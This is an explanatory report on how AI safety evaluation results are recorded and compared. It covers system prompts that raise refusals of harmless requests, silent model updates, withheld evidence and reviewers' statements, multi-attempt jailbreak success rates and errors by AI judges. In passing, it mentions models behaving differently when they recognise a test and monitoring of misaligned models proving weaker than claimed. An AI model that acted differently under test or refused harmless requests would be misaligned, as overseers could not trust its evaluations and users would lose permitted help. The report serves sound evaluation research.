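In Anthropic's harmful-request test, a system prompt raised the safety score by almost five points. A higher score can mean that the model recognises harmful requests better, or only that it refuses more requests of every kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people detect faint signals.

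The method needs both harmful and harmless requests. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. The criterion measures how readily it refuses requests of either kind, and a lower value means more refusals.

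Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.56 and a criterion (c) of 0. A stricter system prompt could lower c to −0.4 and leave d′ unchanged. The model would then refuse about 95% of harmful requests, which looks like progress, but also about 19% of harmless ones.

The study found that system prompts mostly have this second kind of effect. It covered 13 models, ten of which received the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. The main results held for those ten models and for all 13 on the 28 requests they shared, though comparisons between models depended partly on the mix of requests. A record of a safety result should therefore include the system prompt. If the evaluator also tested harmless requests, the record should include the refusal rate for those, because readers can't tell from the harmful-request score alone whether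 a model is safer or just more reluctant to answer.

There is less evidence on small changes to the wording of a safety test. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot that presented the same requests in different frames, including one described as an evaluation and one described as real use. The researchers collected 5,040 responses from six models and had two AI judges grade them. By both judges' grades, the evaluation frame had the fewest harmful responses. One judge's grades showed a difference of 2.5 percentage points, but with that judge only one of five comparisons between models was statistically significant, which could be luck. The results are a reason to publish the exact prompt, but with only 20 groups of related items, the pilot can't reliably estimate how much the wording matters.

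Randomness in the model's answers also changes results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the same prompts with different temperatures and random seeds. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of the prompts were highly unstable, meaning the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For models of this size, one recorded answer per prompt is weak evidence of whether the model handles a given request safely, even if the overall refusal rate barely changes between runs. Larger current models may be steadier.

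### Software and serving

An evaluator can publish the harness, prompt and settings and still leave out what changed the score. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each item's score with the one Stanford had published. The items matched in 39 of the 42 pairs of model and benchmark, and in most of those nearly all the scores matched too. The exceptions had three causes.

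The three pairs of runs without matching items all involved Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product. In these runs, all 1,000 position numbers agreed but none of the questions did. HELM builds a table of product pairs with the data library pandas, then picks 1,000 rows using a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different product pairs. The team confirmed this by running HELM with both versions of the library. Two records could have correctly listed the same harness recipe, data files and seed and still described different tests.

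On SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of simple deduction, Pythia scored zero in Stanford's run and slightly above zero in the new one. HELM's settings cut off each answer at the first line break, and every answer in Stanford's run began with one, so the harness scored only blanks. Stanford's run had probably used the hosting company Together AI, while the new one used Hugging Face software locally. The published scores didn't show this, so the team had to work it out from HELM's source code and internal files. The same fault would be worse in a safety test, where a model could get a perfect score because blank answers to harmful requests contain nothing harmful.

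WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, had scores that agreed on about 92% of items for all three models. Its temperature is 1.0, so some disagreement is normal. Suppose a run gets item i right with probability p_i. Two independent runs agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree on item i) = p_i² + (1 − p_i)²

An item that the model gets right half the time will agree in only half of such comparisons. For an item it gets right 4% of the time, the figure is about 92%. Averaged over all items, with p̄ as the mean of the p_i, the agreement is

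p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 Var(p_i)

The last term is there because runs agree more often on very easy and very hard items than on middling ones. Agreement of 92% is therefore consistent with chance alone. The two average scores can also differ by less than eight points, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Recorded settings can be wrong too. Batzner and colleagues found that the published run's configuration specified five answers per question, but its files contain only one.

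Some small differences remained, mainly for Pythia, which gave different answers to the same questions. The cause could be the model file, its numerical precision, how the software splits text into tokens, or the low-level code that does the arithmetic, but the records don't contain enough information to determine which.

### Different measurements under one name

People have already used the name "perplexity" for two different measurements. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. This can mislead people who compare compressed models with their originals. If one team measured the original per token and another measured a compressed copy per word, the copy would look about 60% worse even if compression had done no damage.

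The conversion also differs between models. Since both versions start from the same total error,

word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(tokens ÷ words)

The figures in Batzner and colleagues' paper imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B. For OPT-6.7B, the perplexities are 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies about 1.05 tokens per word. An analyst who has the token and word counts can convert one score to the other exactly, but without them, a correction that works for one model will be wrong for another.

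"Pass rate" is similarly ambiguous in agent tests. The same ShellBench runs gave an average success rate of 44.4% for a single attempt, a 61.2% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and a 28.2% chance of success in all three.

Safety rates can differ in the same way. V3AST-Bench counts a task as harmful if harm occurs in any of four attempts. If an agent had a 10% chance of causing harm on each attempt at each task, and the attempts were independent, its rate would be

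1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Another evaluator who ran each task once would report about 10% for the same agent. If evaluators record both figures as "attack success rate", the records also need fields for the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results.

### Hosted models that change

When a model runs on a company's servers, the conditions of a test can change after the evaluator has recorded them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offer version names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic was the only provider whose safety evaluation named a fixed version that customers could call, but some of the figures in that evaluation were maximums over several internal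 versions. None of the nine let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

A dated model name offers more protection than a general one, but perhaps not completely. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran an experiment on GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and repeated it in September 2026. The model was asked to act as an investor, read a start-up's pitch and decide how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. The two runs used identical prompts, made 5,400 calls each and requested the same dated version.

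Facchini measured nine effects in units of d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Founders from elite universities received more money in both years, but the advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37. An advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine effects found a change that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after corrections for testing nine effects with only 36 founder names. There is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern shifted, but only weak evidence about which biases changed. The 2025 run didn't save the model name that the API returned, so the identity of the earlier model has to be inferred from the surviving code.

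The same study found a clearer change over a shorter period. Between two runs of Claude Fable 5.1 with the same settings, five weeks apart, the elite-university advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the result held after the corrections. GPT-4.1's advantage hardly changed over the same five weeks. In Claude's second run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so the way the model was served may have changed partway through. But Facchini repeated the run only once per model and so couldn't estimate how much two runs of an unchanged model normally differ.

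*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for changes more directly. Many APIs can return the probability that the model gave to a word, and this number usually shifts slightly when the model or its software changes. The researchers requested one token and its probability every hour from 189 services at ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights don't change. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method is very sensitive, so some of the changes may have been too small to affect a safety score.

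The same model can also differ between providers on the same day. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's API doesn't have, so a GPT-5 model could look safer on Azure. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not.

A model can change while its average score stays the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers deliberately altered two models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would not have revealed it. The researchers also measured how much the results varied when the model stayed the same, a baseline that Facchini's study lacked.

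### What can be recovered

An analyst who finds a gap in a record can sometimes fill it. The chances depend on which field is missing and on whether the log or item-level data survives:

| Missing field | How to recover it | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Compare the prompts in the item file with those of public harnesses. | The identity of a developer's in-house harness |
| System prompt | Read it in the full log. | The exact text, if only the answers survive |
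| Temperature and token limit | Look up the defaults for that version of the harness. | Whether the evaluator changed the defaults |
| Test items | Compare hashes or the questions themselves. | Which items an old average covered |
| Metric and number of attempts | Recalculate the score from the item-level data. | What the average meant, if only the average survives |
| Serving platform | Check the harness's source code and run files. | The precision and filters in use that day |
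| Model version | Combine the test date with the provider's release notes. | Any change that the provider didn't announce |

A recovered value is often a guess, and the record should mark it as one so that nobody mistakes a harness's default for a logged setting.

Identifying an undisclosed setting does not show how much it changed a score. An analyst who learns that one safety score came from Codex and another from Mini-SWE-agent has a possible reason for the difference between them. The only way to measure the harness's effect is to run the same model in both, as Hugging Face did to settle the LLaMA 65B dispute. Until someone does that, a report can show the two scores side by side with their conditions, but the difference between them is not an estimate of the difference between the models.

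An undisclosed model version is harder to recover than an undisclosed harness or prompt. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Such tools can show that a model is not the one named, but they are much less reliable at detecting a subtle change within one model. To detect that, the evaluator needs answers or word probabilities saved on the day of the test, which nobody can create afterwards.

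The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can later call exactly the same model. Most developers of closed models offer nothing similar and retire old models on their own schedule. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later.

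## Recording evidence that developers cannot publish

Published results lack some details because nobody wrote them down, and others because developers withhold them on purpose. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain questions that are dangerous in themselves. Tests like this are a key part of companies' plans for managing severe risks, and 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A record must leave out the secret questions, but it can include most of the details around them and show what is missing, why, and who has seen it.

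### How much each reason for secrecy justifies

Developers have four main reasons to withhold test material: misuse, contamination of training data, trade secrets and security.

The risk of misuse justifies withholding questions and answers that would help an attacker, and sometimes the prompting techniques that got the model to answer. A developer can usually still publish the outline of a question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example using an invented question about modifying a pathogen. It blacks out the pathogen, the trait and the procedure, but readers can still see that the task calls for genetic targets, step-by-step laboratory work and a way to verify the result, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

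Contamination is a reason to hide items, reference answers and perhaps the detailed grading rules, but only until the developer retires the test. It is also a weak reason to hide every item. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that publishing a single example keeps most of the benefit of a private test.

Trade secrets can cover an in-house harness, a training method or a model that the company hasn't released. One heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to a model only as "Model 2". A stable pseudonym like this can hide a model's name while still letting readers see that two claims are about the same model. Security justifies withholding details that would help someone get around a safeguard, such as what a filter misses, but it doesn't justify withholding whether the filter was on during the test.

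| Detail | Possible reason to withhold it | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Misuse, contamination | Their number, format and topic, and one redacted example |
| Prompting methods and tools | Misuse, trade secrets | The general method and the effort spent on it |
| In-house harness | Trade secrets | Its name and version |
| Grading rules | Contamination | The judge's version and how often it disagrees with people |
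| Safeguards | Security | Which ones were on |
| Unreleased model | Trade secrets | A stable pseudonym |
| Numbers of items, attempts and successes | Rarely any | The numbers |

A developer could also use any of the four reasons as an excuse to hide a bad result, so readers need a way to check whether the stated reason is the real one.

### What model reports leave out

One way is to compare what different companies disclose about similar tests. STREAM makes this easier because it is a fixed checklist. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the evaluator built and graded the test and drew out the model's abilities, the results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions.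 A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it.

Under STREAM, developers can omit sensitive details without losing points if they confirm in the report that they gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report on a very poor test could get full marks. Information has to be in the report itself, so a link to an evaluation record wouldn't count. A developer could make the information usable by both people and programs by generating the report's summary from the record.

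Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, then all three settled the disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one test in the three reports, including eight that were met fully. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

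Secrecy explains only some of what the reports leave out. None of them included an example question, a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would prove the conclusion wrong. Concerns about misuse or trade secrets might justify leaving out some of the methods, but a developer can redact an example question and can say what result would change its conclusion without revealing any questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to fix problems in laboratory procedures, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. If one company can safely publish a detail, secrecy is probably not why another left it out.

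The same test shows how much a detail that is harmless to publish can matter. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated its format, and SecureBio published its recommended format only afterwards, but a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

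Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The findings are also more than a year old and cover only chemical and biological benchmarks.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A checklist can show that evidence is missing, but not what a developer may still claim without it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this, which would apply to papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The rule covers claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, that its safeguards are adequate, or that it falls below some threshold of danger. It covers a score only if the paper uses the score to support such a claim.

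Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most machine-learning research, stronger claims come with more material for others to check, but stronger safety claims often come with less. The first part of their remedy is a claim inventory. For each safety claim, the paper would list the evidence needed to check it, who can see that evidence, and the main uncertainties. It would also state which version of the model the evaluators tested, in what setting, and with which judge, monitoring and other components. A good evaluation record already has most of these fields.

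Each claim then goes into one of three tiers, according to who can inspect the evidence. The paper illustrates this with an invented model called Frontier-7B. The claim is that, after safety training, the model stays below a "medium uplift" threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence is a private set of 2,400 prompts. In the paper's example this claim is in the controlled tier, but the rules would treat it differently in each:

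| Tier | Who can inspect the evidence | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using published prompts, code, grading rules and model version | The model stays below the threshold on this test. |
| Controlled | A confidential panel, while the public gets a summary, the reasons for redaction and the panel's statement | The same, with the panel's caveats |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | The company ran an internal test, which readers may treat as background. |

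The public tier lets a developer release substitutes for dangerous prompts. A successful rerun would then confirm only the result on the substitutes, which might be easier or harder than the originals.

In the controlled tier, the panel would receive all 2,400 prompts, the judge's instructions, the score for each prompt and access to the exact model. The imagined panel finds the claim adequately supported but adds three caveats. The evaluators didn't give the model agent tools, and they didn't check whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. The AI judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers, and the developer hadn't allowed for this in its threshold calculation. If the sample is typical, the judge would have graded about 190 of the 2,400 answers differently from people, which could matter a lot if the score was close to the threshold.

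In the restricted tier, the developer has to limit its claim to what the available evidence supports, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call right-scaling. It could no longer say that the model is below the threshold or that the test justifies a release. The model may be as safe as before, but readers have less reason to believe that it is safe.

The example also contains an error that a structured record might have exposed. It states that training "reduces" the refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94%, but the word should evidently be "increases".

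Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that some evidence is too dangerous to release. They reply that only the public tier requires release, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine secret material. Another objection is that a rerun can't show how a model behaves in real use. They reply that the inventory at least makes this uncertainty visible.

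Another objection is that the panel could leak secrets or become too close to the companies. The paper proposes three-year terms, access logs, a ban on local copies, and recusal for anyone who has written a paper with the submitters in the previous five years. These rules would help but would also shrink a pool of experts that is already small by the paper's own account. The pilot would review at most five papers per conference cycle, at 40 to 60 hours per paper.

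Critics might also say that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that if a company can't meet even the controlled tier, that is informative about its claim. Their reply to the last objection, that companies don't need NeurIPS at all, is less convincing. They say companies submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it legitimacy, but companies make many of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which they publish themselves. However, the tiers don't depend on a conference, and anyone who publishes an evaluation record could state which tier its evidence belongs to.

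### What a record can hold instead of the evidence

Suppose that Developer A, the invented company from earlier sections, also tests its model on 300 secret questions about biological weapons. Its Every Eval Ever record could include these free-form details:

```json
"additional_details": {
  "items_status": "withheld",
  "items_reason": "misuse",
  "items_count": "300",
  "items_hash": "hash of the question file",
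  "items_access": "government AI institutes, on request",
  "items_review": "address of Reviewer B's signed statement"
}
```

Developers would have to agree on the names of these fields before programs could rely on them. Each entry supports a limited conclusion:

| Entry | What a reader can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A file that the developer produces later is the one it hashed. | Whether the questions were any good, and whether the score came from them |
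| Signed statement | This reviewer made this statement. | Whether the reviewer was right, independent and fully informed |
| Access condition | Certain people can apply to see the evidence. | Whether anyone has looked |
| "Withheld", with a reason | The developer has the detail and chose not to publish it. | Whether the reason is genuine |

**The hash** needs some care. If Developer A hashed only the questions, anyone who suspected that they came from a public benchmark could hash the benchmark and compare. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string, r, to the question file, m, before computing the hash:

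h = H(r ∥ m)

H is the hash function and ∥ means that one text follows the other. Developer A publishes h before the test and keeps r and m private. A reviewer who later receives both can recompute h and confirm that nobody swapped the questions after seeing the results.

With a separate random string for each question, the developer can reveal one question without the rest. For questions q₁ to qₙ, it computes

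hᵢ = H(rᵢ ∥ qᵢ)

R = H(h₁ ∥ h₂ ∥ … ∥ hₙ)

and publishes R at the start. To reveal question 17 later, it publishes q₁₇, r₁₇ and the list of individual hashes. Anyone can then check that the question's hash is in the list and that the list produces R. This would let a developer publish the example question that STREAM asks for and prove that it belonged to the test. If the developer chooses the example it may be a flattering one, so it would be better for an outsider to pick the number.

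The random strings would give two developers different hashes for the same question, so analysts could no longer match them. A reviewer with access to both files could compare them and publish only the number of shared questions.

A developer could also hash ten sets of questions and later mention only the one with the best score. To guard against this, the developer would have to register every hash and the planned test with an outsider before testing.

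**Signed statements** can use existing technology. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys several systems. One, in-toto, records and verifies the steps a team took to produce a piece of software. Verifiable Credentials is a web standard for representing signed claims. SCITT, an internet standard, registers signed statements in a log that nobody can rewrite and issues a receipt for each. The log could provide the outside evidence of when a developer published a hash. SCITT's designers deliberately left the meaning of the statements to its users, so AI evaluators would have to define what a phrase like "reviewed all test items" commits a reviewer to.

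A signature can also end up on the wrong claim. Tiltack and colleagues describe a case in which someone edits a claim after a person has approved it, and the approval stays on the new version. If Reviewer B's statement includes a hash of the exact claim, a program can detect the change. But the hash doesn't show whether the reviewer was right to approve the claim. In one study that Tiltack and colleagues cite, an automated checker accepted 291 of 302 answers labeled "unsupported", and signing those approvals would not have made them more reliable. Tiltack and colleagues' protocol for linking claims, evidence and approvals still needs independent testing.

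A record should have separate values for "withheld", "not recorded", "not measured" and zero. If a field in an Every Eval Ever record is empty, readers can't tell whether the value is secret or missing, and they may mistake it for a result. METR (2026) found an example of this mistake in a February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic used a survey about model use as evidence that its model could not automate research. The company's summary counted one missing response as negative. The sample was small enough for METR to criticise its size, so even one response could make a noticeable difference.

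### When an outsider sees the withheld evidence

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, shows how much a reviewer's statement can add. It covers February to July in 186 pages, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.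 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A careful reader who saw only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. If Anthropic had published a record with the examples marked "withheld" for security reasons, the reader would have known that they existed but not that they were unfavourable. The reviewers could say whether the withheld evidence was favourable without publishing it.

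The terms of the review affect how much weight it deserves. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of it or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments, none of which altered their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but readers can't know about reviews that a developer has vetoed. A record that cites a reviewer's statement should therefore indicate whether the developer could have blocked that statement.

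METR's later reviews had different terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An evaluation record could include a similar list for each claim.

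Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason to withhold research data, but it doesn't justify a misleading summary. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that more than two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That wording would have given competitors little extra help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

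Readers who can't see the evidence must decide how much to trust the reviewer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read METR as implying that its unpublished case was stronger than its published one. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, wished for fewer redactions, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full report. Another reader could reasonably give the unpublished evidence less weight, since METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

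A reviewer that works with several developers can make its statements easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information from any of them was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. If reviewers used the same wording each time, a program could find every claim that depends on hidden evidence.

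Reviewers need to record at least two separate judgments: whether they think the claim is true, and whether the developer's evidence supports it. A simple "verified" mark would lose too much of what these reviewers found. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its own conclusion partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

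## When safety results measure the same thing

Two developers could publish complete records of their safety tests and still have scores that nobody can meaningfully compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out what a meaningful comparison needs. They write about red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave, but say their argument also applies to other kinds of evaluation.

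### From a score to a conclusion

The argument has five steps:

1. A score is an estimate. It summarises what happened in one test, but readers want to know something broader, such as how often the system would comply with harmful requests of that kind. This broader quantity is the estimand.
2. An estimand depends on the success criteria (which answers count as harmful), a distribution of goals (what people might ask for, and how often) and the test conditions.
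3. Anyone who concludes from two scores that one system is safer is comparing two estimands, with the scores as evidence.
4. The estimands must therefore be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence.
5. Each score must also measure its estimand accurately, which they call measurement validity.

They illustrate this with an imagined clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. That is a descriptive claim about the people in the trial. An inferential claim extends it to patients in general, so the researchers have to rule out chance. The evaluative claim that the new treatment is superior needs further support, because the treatment might have serious side effects or cost too much.

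Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Adding patients wouldn't make that comparison valid, and neither would a confidence interval, which covers only the chance variation from sampling.

In symbols, let L be the system under the test conditions, q a request and D the distribution of goals. The success criteria s give 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. With one attempt per request, the estimand is

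α = P(s(L(q), q) = 1), with q drawn from D

Evaluators can't observe α. They choose n requests and ask a judge, J, about each answer:

score = (1/n) × Σ J(L(qᵢ), qᵢ)

The score can mislead if the chosen requests don't represent D, or if J disagrees with s.

### One attempt or fifty

Suppose two developers have equally safe models, each of which complies with any given harmful request 1% of the time. One developer sends each request once and reports 1%. The other sends each request 50 times and counts it as a failure if the model complies at least once. If the attempts are independent, that developer should expect to report

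1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

Both figures are correct. The 1% applies to someone who asks once, and the 39.5% to someone who keeps trying. But a reader who saw only the two rates would think one model was almost 40 times as dangerous as the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in a published comparison of two ways to make a model misbehave, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from the best of 392 answers to each request and the 31% from a single answer. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives at least one success 98% of the time.

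The formula can't safely convert one rate into the other, because it assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of compliance. If a model always complies with four requests out of 400 and never with the other 396, its single-attempt and 50-attempt rates are both 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models, which answered 100 harmful prompts 49 times each at a range of settings. The average single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

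Treating attempts as independent is a further assumption. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of research on AI evaluation and safety, that near-identical attempts, varied attempts and attempts that adapt to earlier answers produce different curves. They recommend that evaluators choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report both per-attempt and cumulative rates. If the item-level data includes every attempt, readers can calculate either rate themselves.

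### Which requests the score is about

Differences in the distribution of goals cause a similar problem. Even with the same judge and one attempt each, rates measured on OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations and Anthropic's harmful requests would apply to different populations of requests.

Comparisons within one developer's results can fail this way too. If a model complies with 10% of requests about crime and 30% of requests about adult content, it may be weaker on adult content, or the crime requests may have been easier to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues note that evaluators have no standard way to match difficulty across kinds of harm. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use, because the rates would then show how often the model fails on each in practice.

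One score can also be used to estimate two different quantities. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. The averages look similar, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions could have given a different result. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a safety test, performance on the wider set is nearly always what matters, since few users will send the exact requests in the test.

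Giving two models the same requests doesn't make a comparison valid if one model has trained on them. Different sets of requests may still allow a valid comparison if they represent the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition of toxicity but different tests in English and French.

The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of them at the first attempt. One prompt asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the AI companies' policies forbids a model to explain. Ten prompts were about political activities. The researchers judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of these, might violate it for seven and would not violate it for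 two. A high compliance rate on those ten is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a rate

Even with sound requests, the rate depends on the judge. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average,

score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

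Solving for α gives a correction:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

Take an invented Developer C, which tests its model on 400 harmful requests before and after a safety update. According to the judge, the model complies with 20 requests before the update and 18 after it, a fall of 10%. Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Then the true rates are about

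before: (0.050 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 2.1%

after: (0.045 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.5%

The true fall is 25%. About 12 of the flagged answers are false alarms in each test, so the number of harmful answers drops from about eight to about six, and the constant 12 hides most of the improvement. The result changes quickly with the false positive rate:

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | True rate before | True rate after | Fall |
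|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |

If the judge also missed the same share of harmful answers each time, both true rates would be higher but the percentage fall would be the same. False alarms matter so much here because harmful answers are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI systems that label harmful posts.

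A false positive rate of 3% is realistic for an AI judge, but it is unrealistic to expect one to catch every harmful answer. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how two AI judges, Llama Guard and one based on DeepSeek, graded the same 400 answers to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The DeepSeek judge flagged 3.85% of the answers that Llama Guard marked safe and did not flag 41.9% of those that Llama Guard marked unsafe. Llama Guard also makes mistakes, so these figures measure disagreement, not error. For *IndicSafe* (2026), researchers checked 400 of GPT-4o's safety judgments on answers in South Asian languages and found 33 harmful answers marked safe and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe.

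Missed answers are especially misleading when a developer reports a rate of zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions for real users, the judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge has a 20% chance of catching each harmful answer and a model gives four, the judge will miss all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The paper concludes that readers can learn almost nothing about the true rate from a near-zero rate reported by such a judge.

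Developer C shouldn't announce a 25% improvement, though. The number of false alarms would vary by three or four between tests by chance, which is more than the two-answer fall. The safety update may also have changed the judge's accuracy. If the model's new refusals were easier to recognise and the false positive rate fell from 3% to 2.5%, the judge would report 18 instead of 20 even if the model were as harmful as before.

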